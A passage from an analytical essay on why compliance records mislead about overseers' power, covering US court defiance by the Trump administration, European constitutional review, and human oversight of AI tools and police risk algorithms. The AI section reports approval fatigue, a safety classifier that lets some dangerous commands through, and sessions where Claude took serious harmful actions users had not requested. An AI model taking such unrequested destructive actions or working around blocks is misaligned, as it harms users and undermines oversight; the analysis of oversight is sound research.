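| Just Security, March 2026 | Cases outside the detention wave in which a judge found or voiced concern about non-compliance | 34 |
| Pompilio and Wittes, April 2026 | Immigration detention cases with a violated order | 300 |
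| Just Security, June 2026 | Immigration detention cases with non-compliance | At least 740 |

The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. ProPublica's *Tracking Habeas Cases* had counted 24,403 petitions by March 2026, and 300 is about 1.2 percent of that. But many petitions never lead to an order that the government could disobey. By February, judges had ruled a detention illegal in at least 4,421 cases, according to a Reuters count in Alaska Native News' *Courts Have Ruled That ICE Illegally Jailed People More Than 4,400 Times*. The 110 late releases are about 2.5 percent of that number. Both percentages are too low if the database missed many violations, as its creators expect it did.

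The totals also went out of date quickly. Lawfare's count had passed 350 within a week (Roberts, Pompilio and Patja, 2026, *Katherine Pompilio on Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*). Late in 2026 the Justice Department put the number of petitions since January 2025 at more than 97,000 (quoted in Vladeck, *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*). Comparing that number with the 740 cases known in June would make the government look far more obedient than it was, because the petitions had five more months to accumulate.

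Many of these violations were probably not defiance. The government's lawyers were understaffed and had far more cases than they could handle. In December 2026 Jason Pulliam, a Trump-appointed federal judge in Texas, wrote that violations in immigration cases had reached "a nearly unimaginable level". Officials had deported a man to Honduras despite Pulliam's order, but the judge accepted that they had not meant to break it and declined to pursue contempt.

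The same problem arises outside immigration. In October 2026 a judge ordered the administration to stop running political advertisements at public expense, and two of them then aired nearly 400 times. The Justice Department apologised, saying its lawyers had not seen the emailed order until the next morning (Common Dreams, *Trump DOJ Apologizes After Taxpayer-Funded Propaganda Ads Defy Judge's Order to Stop*). If that is true, the violation was an error. Pompilio and Wittes argue that such explanations become harder to believe when the same failures recur in court after court. Repetition may also mean that the government took on more detentions than it could manage lawfully and did not much care, which is hard to classify as either error or defiance.

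### What the Supreme Court asked of the government

Farrier writes that by late December 2025 the administration had asked the Supreme Court 32 times for emergency relief from lower-court rulings. The Court had ruled at least partly in the administration's favour 23 times. The administrations of George W. Bush and Barack Obama together made eight such requests in 16 years.

These decisions gave the government few orders to disobey. Those who had to give way were mostly trial judges, who rarely defy the Supreme Court. A compliance rate that included these decisions would be close to perfect, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the president would obey an order he disliked.

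The government's success has several possible causes. It did not seek emergency relief from most of the rulings it lost, so it could bring the cases it was most likely to win. The justices may also agree with it. Farrier cites research finding that the justices of the Roberts Court are far less likely to check a president of their own party. Coan (2025), in *The Appellate Void*, suggests that the Court may also have a strategic reason to rule for the president often enough that he prefers appealing a trial judge's order to defying it. Coan treats this as one possible motive alongside ideological sympathy and a sincere belief in broad executive power.

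The Court has taken some hard cases and ruled against the president. In February 2026 it held, six to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, does not allow him to impose tariffs. Trump announced new tariffs under a different law the same day. This complied with the ruling, which covered only the first law. A compliance record would count this as full obedience, but the ruling constrained him only to the extent that the replacement tariffs fell short of the old ones. He also had a lawful alternative ready, which made the ruling easier to obey.

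Another ruling, *Trump v. Cook*, may matter more in later disputes. The Court affirmed that judges can examine a president's stated reasons to prevent pretext, according to *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* (Goodman and Morganstein-Foley, 2026). Trial judges can now use the ruling to question the president's motives, which a court that avoided every confrontation would probably not have allowed.

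### J.G.G. and Abrego Garcia

Two rulings from April 2025 show what happened when the Court did ask for something unwelcome. In March, Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. On March 15, Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the government from using the act to transfer groups of Venezuelans to El Salvador, and said aloud in court that the planes should turn around. Two planeloads of migrants covered by the order still went to El Salvador, which imprisoned them.

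In *Trump v. J.G.G.*, on April 7, the Supreme Court ruled for the government, holding that the migrants had brought their challenge in the wrong way and that the lower courts had lacked jurisdiction to grant relief. But it also required the government to warn detainees before removing them under the act and to give them time to go to the proper court. Bradley and Siegel see the ruling as judicial self-protection, and some observers compared it to *Marbury*.

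Later that week, without dissent, the justices told the government to "facilitate" the return of the wrongly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia from El Salvador. They also told the trial judge to respect the executive's role in foreign affairs. Bradley and Siegel think the justices qualified the order in these ways to make defiance less likely.

The selection argument implies that soft orders like these should have been fairly safe. Within days, however, evidence was mounting that the administration was trying to resist both rulings, according to Just Security's *The Supreme Court's Next 100 Days*. In Abrego Garcia's case, the trial judge asked what officials were doing to bring him back and found a "willful and bad faith refusal" to provide the information. The government had insisted that it could not return him, but it did so in June 2025 and then prosecuted him.

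A researcher could score *Abrego Garcia* as compliance, since Abrego Garcia came back, or as two months of obstruction followed by compliance. The finding of bad faith concerned the trial judge's demands for information, not whether the government disobeyed the Supreme Court. Bradley and Siegel write that the administration has failed to comply with orders of both the lower courts and the Supreme Court, but this is the judgment of two scholars, not a court.

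The original dispute in *J.G.G.* is even less settled. Boasberg found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt, which justifies further investigation but is not a verdict. In April 2026 a divided appeals panel told him to end his inquiry. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Moment for the Rule of Law*, the panel held that his orders had not been clear and unambiguous. The full appeals court heard the case on September 29. Boston 25 News' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* reports that many of its judges seemed sceptical of the government, though they gave no date for a decision. The government maintains that it complied. This is the best-known allegation of defiance, and more than 18 months after the flights the courts had still not finally decided whether it was true.

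The Supreme Court did not retreat after the reports of resistance. Shortly after midnight on April 19, 2025, it temporarily blocked removals under the Alien Enemies Act from northern Texas, and in May it extended the pause. Trump complained on social media that the Court would not let him "get criminals out of our country". The April order was much simpler than the earlier ones, and any removal flight that left would plainly violate it. The formal version of Staton and Vanberg's theory predicts such clear orders when a government needs more pressure. The order is also evidence against the view that courts always ask for less when they expect resistance.

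These cases are too few to give a reliable compliance rate. If the Court had given the administration six unwelcome orders and the administration had resisted two, the rate would be 67 percent. That is below the trial judges' rough figure of 88 percent, but scoring a single case differently would change the Court's rate to 50 or 83 percent. The two April rulings do suggest that the Court's authority does not guarantee prompt obedience.

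### Other reasons why trial judges meet more defiance

The Supreme Court could have a better compliance record than the trial courts even if it took its cases at random. Coan points out that few Americans can name a federal trial judge, so a president can portray defying one as resisting an obscure official appointed by the other party. Defying the Supreme Court would attract far more attention. A trial judge's ruling also binds no other court, which limits what the government loses by leaving it in place.

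Trial judges may also make more legal mistakes. The administration gives this explanation, and a White House spokeswoman said higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings". Will Chamberlain, of the conservative Article III Project, told the Associated Press that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". The review gives this view some support, since in 15 of the 31 lawsuits a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the trial judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or both.

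For example, Judge Sunshine Sykes ruled in December 2025 against the policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official said the ruling was not binding, and the government kept denying detainees around the country a chance of release. Sykes issued a second, angrier ruling in February. In March an appeals court blocked it, finding that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide.

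A party must obey an order until a court suspends it, so disobeying it before then is still noncompliance even if the party later wins. Leaving out all 15 lawsuits would also be too generous to the government, because in some of them the higher court may have objected only to the remedy for the violation. Even if all 15 were excluded, 16 lawsuits would remain, more than the experts could recall from any recent president's full term. Legal error probably explains some of the defiance trial judges faced, but not most of the difference from earlier administrations.

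The influence of the judges' politics is harder to assess. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents had appointed 7. Democratic appointees may be more willing to find a violation, but plaintiffs also choose where to sue and have reason to prefer courts with sympathetic judges.

The government's choice of what to appeal affects both courts' records. After trial judges blocked Trump's executive orders against several law firms, the administration did not appeal at first, though it eventually did. Coan writes that it apparently obeyed the rulings for the firms that had sued, while other firms settled. Four of those that settled each agreed to provide $125 million of free legal work, according to the White House. The government could comply with every ruling and still get much of what it wanted from the firms that did not sue.

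In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court barred most injunctions that protect people beyond the plaintiffs. The government can now use this approach more widely, obeying a ruling for the people who sued and applying the same policy to everyone else. If it doesn't appeal, the question may never reach the Supreme Court, because the plaintiffs won and so cannot appeal. Coan calls the result an "appellate void". Trial judges' orders now require less of the government, so the rate of compliance with them could improve even as the government changes its policy for fewer people.

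The gap between the two courts cannot measure the selection effect, because authority, legal quality and the government's choice of appeals would each produce a gap in the same direction.

### Obedience in form

Officials can disobey without admitting it. Litman and another law professor, Daniel Deacon, use the phrase "legalistic noncompliance" for resistance that officials present as legal argument. In court filings, the Justice Department has usually denied disobeying and has argued over the meaning of words or the scope of an order.

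Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster grants depend on states' cooperation with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overturned the injunction. Smith called this "ham-handed" and ruled that it violated his order. In another case, a judge blocked the deployment of National Guard troops to Portland in October 2025, and the administration then turned to Guard troops from California and Texas. Just Security's study records that the judge called this a "direct contravention" of the first order but did not find the administration in contempt.

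In Colorado, Judge Charlotte Sweeney ordered the release of Ramon Quintero Alvarez, an immigrant who had lived in the United States for over thirty years. Officers returned his belongings, let him walk out of the building, and arrested him again moments later. According to *Trump's ICE Caught Defying Federal Judge as Ruling Exposes Secretive Rearrest Policy* (2026), from the celebrity news site RadarOnline, court records pointed to about 18 such cases. In November 2026 Sweeney held the officials in contempt but imposed no further penalty, because they had abandoned the practice.

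Anyone who counted releases would have recorded all 18 as compliance. The judge found out because the detainee's case was still before her and she could question the officials under oath. The Supreme Court does not usually supervise the parties after it rules. When the government evades a Supreme Court ruling, the dispute tends to come before a trial judge, as it did with Abrego Garcia, and the violation goes on the trial court's record, so part of the Supreme Court's advantage may come from leaving enforcement to trial courts.

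### Small and large demands from the same judges

The second prediction, that larger demands meet more defiance, is easier to test fairly because trial judges have made both small and large demands on the same government. An order to free one detainee leaves the detention policy in place, while an order that blocks a policy can affect thousands of people and one of the president's central campaign promises.

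When judges found violations in detention cases, they nearly always got compliance in the end. In the 31 lawsuits over policy changes and other moves, the government eventually backed down in only about a third. In both groups, the government had already violated an order, and the judges had to rule on the cases brought to them. The Supreme Court's greater prestige and control of its docket cannot explain this difference, so the difference is better evidence for the prediction than the comparison between courts.

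Some of the difference may reflect appeals or practical difficulty rather than unwillingness to give up a policy. The government had more reason to appeal the policy rulings, and higher courts often sided with it, so it did not have to back down. Releasing one person is also simpler than restoring a programme after officials have dismissed its staff.

A case about a single asylum seeker avoids some of these problems. The administration deported a young Salvadoran in March 2026, brought him back, and deported him again in violation of three court orders. Talking Points Memo's *Judge Finds Trump Admin in Contempt of Court Again for Wrongful Deportation* reports that the government admitted the second removal was an error and was prepared to return him. But it opposed his lawyers' demands to release him on arrival and promise not to deport him before a decision on his asylum claim. The government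 was willing to undo its mistake and resisted only the remedies that would limit what it could do next. The judge held the administration in contempt and forbade another removal before a decision on the claim, but she did not order his release.

Trial judges mostly did not respond to violations by holding back on the question of bond, although doing so would have made later rates of compliance with their orders look better. By October 2026 they had ruled against detention without bond more than 21,150 times in a year, according to The New Republic's *Federal Court Hands Trump Major Win on Detaining People Indefinitely*. That month the full appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld the policy by ten votes to seven. Trial judges in those states will now issue fewer orders for bond hearings, so the government will have fewer to disobey. Recorded violations there may fall even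 though more people remain in detention.

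## When does a compliance record understate power?

The missing cases discussed so far are mostly ones in which the government got its way, but the record also omits unlawful plans that the government dropped because it expected to lose in court. These plans produce no ruling for the government to obey. If this happens often, a court may have much more power than its compliance rate suggests. A court that avoids fights early on because it is weak may also gain the strength to win them later.

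### Friedrich's rule

Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, argued that most influence leaves no outward sign, because people adjust in advance to the response they expect. He recounted that Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, could name only one occasion when public opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change course, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought this answer understated the public's influence, since officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves. Because they usually guessed right, they rarely had to reverse a policy.

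An anticipated reaction occurs when one party changes its conduct because of how it expects another to respond. Friedrich's rule is that if we can trace even one reversal to a person or group, they probably influence many other decisions in the same setting. The reversal is evidence that officials have something to anticipate.

He offered the rule as a hypothesis, and it gives no way to estimate how many decisions are affected. But it does suggest that a few defeats that badly hurt the government are better evidence of hidden influence than many orders it hardly noticed. If there are no reversals, the overseer may have complete influence or none.

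### Bills trimmed in advance

In "autolimitation", as Vanberg defines it, a legislature "censors its own behavior preemptively in anticipation of judicial review" (quoted in Engst, *From Guardian to Policy Maker*). France is a good place to look for it because opposition members of parliament can send a law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. Stone Sweet's *Governing with Judges* (2000) reports that about a third of all laws adopted since 1981 had gone to the Council, which annulled at least part of the law in 54 percent of these referrals.

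In 1981 France's new Socialist government wanted to nationalise five industrial groups, 36 banks and two finance companies. Before parliament debated the bill, the government's legal adviser, the Council of State, persuaded it to change how it would compensate shareholders, which made the plan much more expensive. The Constitutional Council struck the law down anyway in January 1982 and described the compensation it would accept. The government wrote these terms into a second bill, which raised the cost by 25 percent. A compliance record would include the second increase but not the first, although the government probably accepted both because of constitutional review.

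After Spain's constitutional court annulled the Socialist government's first abortion reform in 1985, the government considered adding a right to abortion in cases of social hardship, but left it out of the revised bill. Stone Sweet thinks the government probably wanted to avoid more controversy and a second review. The court could not strike down a provision that was never in the bill, so no record of its rulings would include this effect.

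German politicians referred laws to the constitutional court in this way only about three times a year up to 1994. Stone Sweet thinks this number understates the court's influence, because the threat of a referral can itself change a bill. Limbach (2000), then the court's president, made a similar point about complaints from individuals. Only about 2 percent of some 5,000 complaints a year succeeded, but she thought the rulings also influenced how politicians, officials and judges behaved afterwards.

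These claims are plausible but hard to verify. German bills must also get through coalition bargaining and a powerful second chamber, so a bill may shrink for reasons unrelated to the court. Limbach was defending her own institution. A 2 percent success rate would also be normal if most complaints had no merit. Engst writes that scholars had speculated about autolimitation without showing what causes it. The French figures suggest that anticipation has limits. If governments had foreseen the Council's rulings well and wanted to avoid defeat, they would have lost fewer than half of the referrals.

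### Lawmakers who ignore the warning

Lawmakers sometimes pass a law even though they expect a court to strike it down. In December 2008 the German parliament allowed federal police to secretly monitor suspects' online activities. The constitutional court had struck down nearly identical provisions in a state law a few months earlier, and constitutional lawyers warned that it would strike down the new law too.

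Schroeder (2022), in *Pushing Boundaries*, argues that a court becomes more cautious when lawmakers ignore a credible warning. In his model, compliant lawmakers would obey a ruling against their law, while defiant ones value the law enough to evade the ruling. The court does not know which type it faces, but it can see whether the lawmaker ignored a warning. Compliant lawmakers sometimes drop a plan after a warning and defiant ones never do, so a law passed despite a warning is more likely to come from a defiant lawmaker. The court therefore leaves some of these laws standing to avoid a conflict.

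Schroeder tested the idea on 417 provisions from 275 federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015. All the provisions had been challenged in the constitutional court, which struck down 51 percent of them. He searched the final parliamentary debates for members who called a provision unconstitutional. Opposition members say this fairly often, but members of the governing majority embarrass their own side by saying it, so warnings from the majority should be more credible.

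The court was about 10 percentage points more likely to strike down a provision when only the opposition had objected than when nobody had. It was about 21 points less likely when members of the majority had objected too than when only the opposition had. If the judges had simply applied the law, they would probably have struck down more of the provisions that even the government's allies thought unconstitutional.

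The second result rests on only 34 provisions that members of the majority had contested. The coalition that passed the law was still in office when the court ruled in just 18 of these cases, and judges have little reason to worry about a threat of defiance from politicians who have since lost power. The majority's objections may also have been wrong. In the early 1990s more than 100 coalition members objected to limits on claims for property expropriated in eastern Germany, and the court upheld the limits. The model's formula also implies that the share of laws struck down should level off as warnings become more credible, so the formula alone does not explain a fall of 21 points.

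### Two anticipations in one record

Schroeder's model can still show what happens to a compliance rate when both sides look ahead. Suppose 100 governments each plan a plainly unconstitutional law. Ninety would obey a ruling against it, and ten would defy the ruling. A compliant government gains 1 if its law stands and loses 1 if the court strikes it down, so it will pass the law only if the court strikes down no more than half of such laws. The court loses 1 if an unconstitutional law stays in force, and a further k if a government defies its ruling.

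If k is 1, the court will strike down these laws only if at least half of the governments passing them would obey. If k is 4, at least 80 percent would have to obey. The ten defiant governments always pass their laws. If few compliant governments also passed theirs, the court would expect too much defiance to strike down any laws, which would encourage more compliant governments to pass them. If many did, the court would strike down every law, which would discourage them. These effects balance when ten compliant governments pass their laws if k is 1, and when 40 do if k is 4. In both cases the court strikes down half of the laws passed.

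| Situation | Plans dropped | Laws left standing | Rulings obeyed | Rulings defied | Compliance rate | Effective constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, ten defiant governments | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 85% |
| k = 4, ten defiant governments | 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| k = 4, two defiant governments | 90 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 94% |

A plan that a government drops before adopting it is not strictly an eligible case, since the court never had grounds to act. The table still counts all 100 plans because every government would have adopted its plan without the court.

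When compliant governments drop their plans, a larger share of the court's rulings involve governments that would defy them. Ninety of the 100 governments would obey a ruling, but with k at 1 only half of the actual rulings are obeyed. The court's fear of defiance has the opposite effect, because with k at 4 compliant governments expect a more cautious court, so more of them pass unlawful laws and then obey if they lose. The compliance rate rises from 50 to 80 percent while effective constraint falls from 85 to 70 percent.

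The compliance rate is 80 percent in both of the last two situations. It overstates the court's power by 10 points when ten governments are defiant and understates it by 14 when only two are, so someone who knew only the rate could not tell which way it was wrong. Counting the laws that the court left standing would help correct overstatement, but it would not reveal the plans that governments dropped.

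### Goldsmith on delay

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, defended the US Supreme Court's caution in *The Powerful, Resilient, Independent Supreme Court* (July 2026). He thinks the Court's main strategy during the first 18 months of Donald Trump's second term was to "temporize", or delay to gain an advantage. It moved slowly and ruled for the president where the majority thought the law was on his side. It waited for his first surge of new policies to subside and opposed him only when he crossed important lines. Goldsmith thinks a more aggressive Court might have provoked open defiance early on, though he admits nobody can know this for sure.

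Goldsmith's main evidence is that Trump obeyed when the Court ruled against him on matters he cared about, including tariffs, birthright citizenship and the independence of the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump defended sending troops into American cities by saying he had the right to do anything he wanted. Four months later the Court declined to lift a lower court's order against a deployment in Illinois, and according to Goldsmith the administration withdrew all its domestic deployments. A compliance rate would not count the withdrawals from other states, because the order did not cover them.

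Rulings that the president opposed but obeyed are better evidence of power than rulings he welcomed. The timing fits Goldsmith's account, since the administration resisted the Court's April 2025 rulings on deportations but quickly accepted the later ones on troops and tariffs. However, the rulings required different things of the administration. Obeying those on citizenship and the Federal Reserve mostly meant leaving existing arrangements alone, and the president could replace some of the tariffs under another law.

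Goldsmith also argues that the Supreme Court makes lower courts more effective. Lower courts have blocked government actions in well over a hundred cases in which the administration did not ask the Supreme Court for emergency relief. The solicitor general, who represents the government there, applies when the chances are good, and in most of the other cases knows that the Court would probably refuse. The lower courts' orders therefore stay in force partly because the solicitor general expects a refusal. This anticipated reaction does not appear in the Supreme Court's own record.

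It is unclear how many of the hundred or so orders belong in this category. The government may leave an order alone because it protects only a few plaintiffs and officials can apply the policy to everyone else. Trial judges also kept finding violations of their orders well into 2026, so the Supreme Court's support did not ensure that officials obeyed them.

### What delay costs and what the victories prove

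One reply to Goldsmith is that unlawful conduct continues while a court waits. The government collected the tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled against them, and a compliance record omits that year. Delay mattered less for the Illinois deployment, which was already under a lower court's order when the Supreme Court considered it. Delay does more harm when the Court has paused the lower court's order, because officials can then continue the policy.

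The other reply is that the government's obedience to the rulings the Court chose to make cannot show that it would have obeyed the rulings the Court put off. If Goldsmith is right that earlier confrontations risked defiance, the Court's good compliance record at the time overstated what it could have made the president do.

Delay may still have been sensible, since a court may hold back for a year and be stronger afterwards. But as with narrow remedies, obedience may have become easier for other reasons. Trump's first surge of policies had passed by the time of the later rulings, which might have made him more willing to obey regardless of what the Court had done earlier.

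### Seeking out popular cases

A court can also try to gain strength by choosing which cases to hear. Gilbert and Guim, in *Active Virtues* (2021), argue that judges look for "unity" cases, where the legally correct result is also popular with politicians and the public. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), for example, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the unpopular practice of seizing valuable property over relatively minor crimes. India's Supreme Court turned a newspaper article into a petition and issued a popular decision on bonded labour. In the early 1800s, Justice Joseph Story manufactured disagreements in lower courts so that cases would reach the Supreme Court, and Gilbert and Guim think some of these were unity cases.

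They compare a court to an investor who balances stocks and bonds. Popular rulings build legitimacy, which helps the court survive divisive ones. This is their answer to Bickel, who emphasised the cases a court should avoid.

Unity cases also make a compliance rate harder to interpret. Suppose a government obeys five of a court's ten divisive orders. If the court adds 30 popular orders and the government obeys them all, the compliance rate rises from 50 to 87.5 percent, even if the court has gained no power. If the popular rulings do build legitimacy, the government might obey seven of the next ten divisive orders. If it also obeyed another 30 popular orders, the overall rate would rise only to 92.5 percent, and most of the improvement from the original 50 percent would still come from the easy cases. The rate for divisive orders alone would show the gain in power, rising from 50 to 70 percent.

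Gilbert and Guim believe that unity cases have made the US Supreme Court more legitimate, but they are not certain that the Court took the cases for this reason. The Court was legally required to hear one of their main examples, *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966), which struck down state poll taxes. Popular cases may also reach a court because the more divisive ones have been left out.

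### Conditions for overstatement and understatement

Whether a compliance rate is too high or too low depends mainly on the matters that never led to an order, including plans the government dropped and cases the court avoided. The rate understates the court's power if the share of these matters in which fear of the court changed the government's conduct is above the compliance rate, and overstates it if the share is below. In the table's second situation, governments dropped 50 of the 75 plans that led to no ruling, or 67 percent, so the compliance rate of 80 percent overstates the court's power. In the third, they dropped 90 of 95, or 95 percent, so the rate understates it. This test assumes that every obeyed order changed what the government did. If the government would have done some of those things anyway, fear of the court has to change its conduct in an even larger share of the other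 matters before the rate understates the court's power.

A high compliance rate can also overstate a court's power by much more than it can understate it. If a court's compliance rate is 95 percent, its effective constraint can be at most 5 points above that rate but up to 95 points below it. A record can greatly understate power only when it is mediocre or poor, which is when observers are least likely to think the court powerful.

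A compliance record is most likely to understate a court's power when governments can predict its rulings, expect someone to challenge an unlawful plan, and would lose a lot if the court struck the plan down. France meets the second condition unusually well because the opposition can refer a law for review as soon as parliament passes it. The court must also be willing to rule when the government does not back down. In Schroeder's model, the court cannot force anyone to obey, but governments drop more unlawful plans when the court minds defiance less.

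A compliance record is more likely to overstate a court's power when governments know that the court often avoids disputes or asks for little. They then have less reason to give up unlawful plans in advance, so these hidden victories become rarer as the court avoids more cases. Governments also have less reason to give up such plans if the law is too unsettled for officials to foresee a defeat, or if the people harmed seldom sue. If a court has gone many years without forcing the government into an unwelcome change, a nearly perfect compliance rate from that period probably overstates the court's power.

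## Where do records of human oversight of AI leave out the hard cases?

People who oversee AI make choices at several points, and each choice can remove cases before anyone records whether the system, or its developer, complied. Users approve or refuse what the system proposes, and businesses that build products on it decide which instructions to give it. Developers decide which models to release and which rules to set for themselves.

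Users usually have different reasons than courts for not intervening. A user may let an AI system carry on out of boredom, lack of time or satisfaction with its work, without thinking that it might disobey. As with a court that turns cases away for lack of time, the compliance rate may then accurately measure obedience, but it still overstates how far people constrain the system.

### Approving commands one at a time

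Claude Code is a programming tool in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. A refused command should not run, so compliance with refusals ought to be nearly perfect.

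Anthropic accepts that most of the commands were probably safe, but it suspects that many users approve them by reflex, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". It suspects this because the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The comparison is weak evidence, since a plan gives a user much more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

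A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

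If the tool obeys every refusal, its compliance rate in this experiment is 100 percent, even though people constrained it in only 13.6 percent of eligible cases. That gap is wider than the one in the newspaper example, and fear of defiance did not cause it.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It was comparing human review with auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated check) reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Willison, who writes a blog on software, pointed out that 11 percent still got through, but agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. The artificial setting does not explain the decline during a session as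 easily, because the conditions were just as artificial at the start. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the quickest to click.

The experiment comes closest to testing for selection, because the researchers decided when the danger appeared. But it tested whether people notice danger, not whether they withhold orders they expect a system to disobey. To test that, researchers would have to vary how likely the system seemed to disobey and see whether people gave fewer orders when disobedience seemed more likely.

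The 97 percent also covers only the requests that users saw. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. If half of 1,000 commands run under such rules and the user refuses 15 of the other 500, the recorded refusal rate is 3 percent, but the user has refused only 1.5 percent of all the commands. Approving a harmless command in advance is reasonable, but that hardly justifies a rule that allows nearly everything.

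In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode's classifier now lets safe actions through, and when it blocks an action, Claude either finds another way to proceed or asks the user. Users therefore see fewer but riskier requests, and they may start refusing far more than 3 percent of them without becoming more careful.

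Anthropic also checked real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, looking for serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. It found them in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. But if the system flagged minor problems more readily in auto mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of the flagged sessions there, even if it was equally common overall. Users also chose their mode, and may have kept manual review for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes.

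### What people interrupt for

A user can also interrupt Claude while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who have used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupt it in 5 percent of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. More experienced users interrupt it in about 9 percent of turns, and they also approve more in advance. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent.

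Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though they may instead be attempting harder tasks. In either case, fewer approvals do not by themselves show that people have stopped overseeing the system.

Most of the interruptions look easy to obey. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32 percent, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 14 percent came from users who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A system could obey all of these and still ignore an order to abandon a task it had nearly finished. But Anthropic lists only common reasons, so there may be harder interruptions among those it leaves out.

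Complex tasks also get less human attention. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made through the service that lets other companies build on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. People had some involvement in 87 percent of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent of those on highly complex ones. Both numbers are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

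Anthropic offers two innocent explanations for this gap. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give the system more freedom. Whatever the cause, the gap would have only a small effect on a compliance record. If simple and complex calls were equally common, simple ones would make up 56 percent of calls with human involvement instead of 50 percent.

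People can also intervene less because a system has earned their trust. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. If Claude made fewer mistakes, there were fewer cases in which people had reason to intervene. To rule out complacency, we would need to know whether interventions fell faster than mistakes.

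Claude also influences which decisions reach a person. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. In about 35 percent of its stops, Claude offers a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asks for approval or confirmation. Anthropic considers these questions a useful form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments. As with treaties, the party being overseen helps select which cases are recorded, so a record of how people answered Claude's questions leaves out every case where it should have asked but didn't.

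### Scores that officials rarely change

Public agencies have counted overrides for longer, mostly with much simpler programs. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present. The program adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection the woman receives. The program cannot block an override, so its compliance rate is 100 percent by design, but officers may not override it when they should.

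Records of human oversight seldom leave out the hard cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the program's score in 95 percent of cases. Officials gave a similar figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times article. But officers could raise a score and not lower it, so the 95 percent includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high, as well as those in which the officer agreed or had no time to think about it. Eticas also mentions evidence that officers relied on the program more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

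The most worrying missing overrides are the low scores that nobody raised. A judicial review covered the killings of 98 women the program had assessed, and the Times found that 55 of them had been scored as negligible or low risk. A killing does not prove that the officer had reason to raise the score at the time. The scores also carry some information. In 2021 about 87 percent of active cases were in the two lowest categories, but those categories accounted for only 56 percent of the killings in the review, so women with higher scores were in much greater danger. This comparison is rough, because the killings happened over several years, but it suggests that officers who usually accept the score are not simply careless. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025.

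In Poland, job counsellors changed even fewer results. From 2014 the country's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. About a third were placed in the lowest profile, which in practice offered most people no support. Counsellors could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had done so at least once. The share of cases changed is therefore a poor measure of how many officials are willing to override a program. Eticas confuses the two when it writes at one point that 95 percent of Spanish officers did not change the score.

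A Polish counsellor who changed a profile had to justify it in writing, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. This example is the closest of these to a weak court's caution, because counsellors held back partly out of fear that an override would get them into trouble, though they feared their own superiors rather than defiance by the program.

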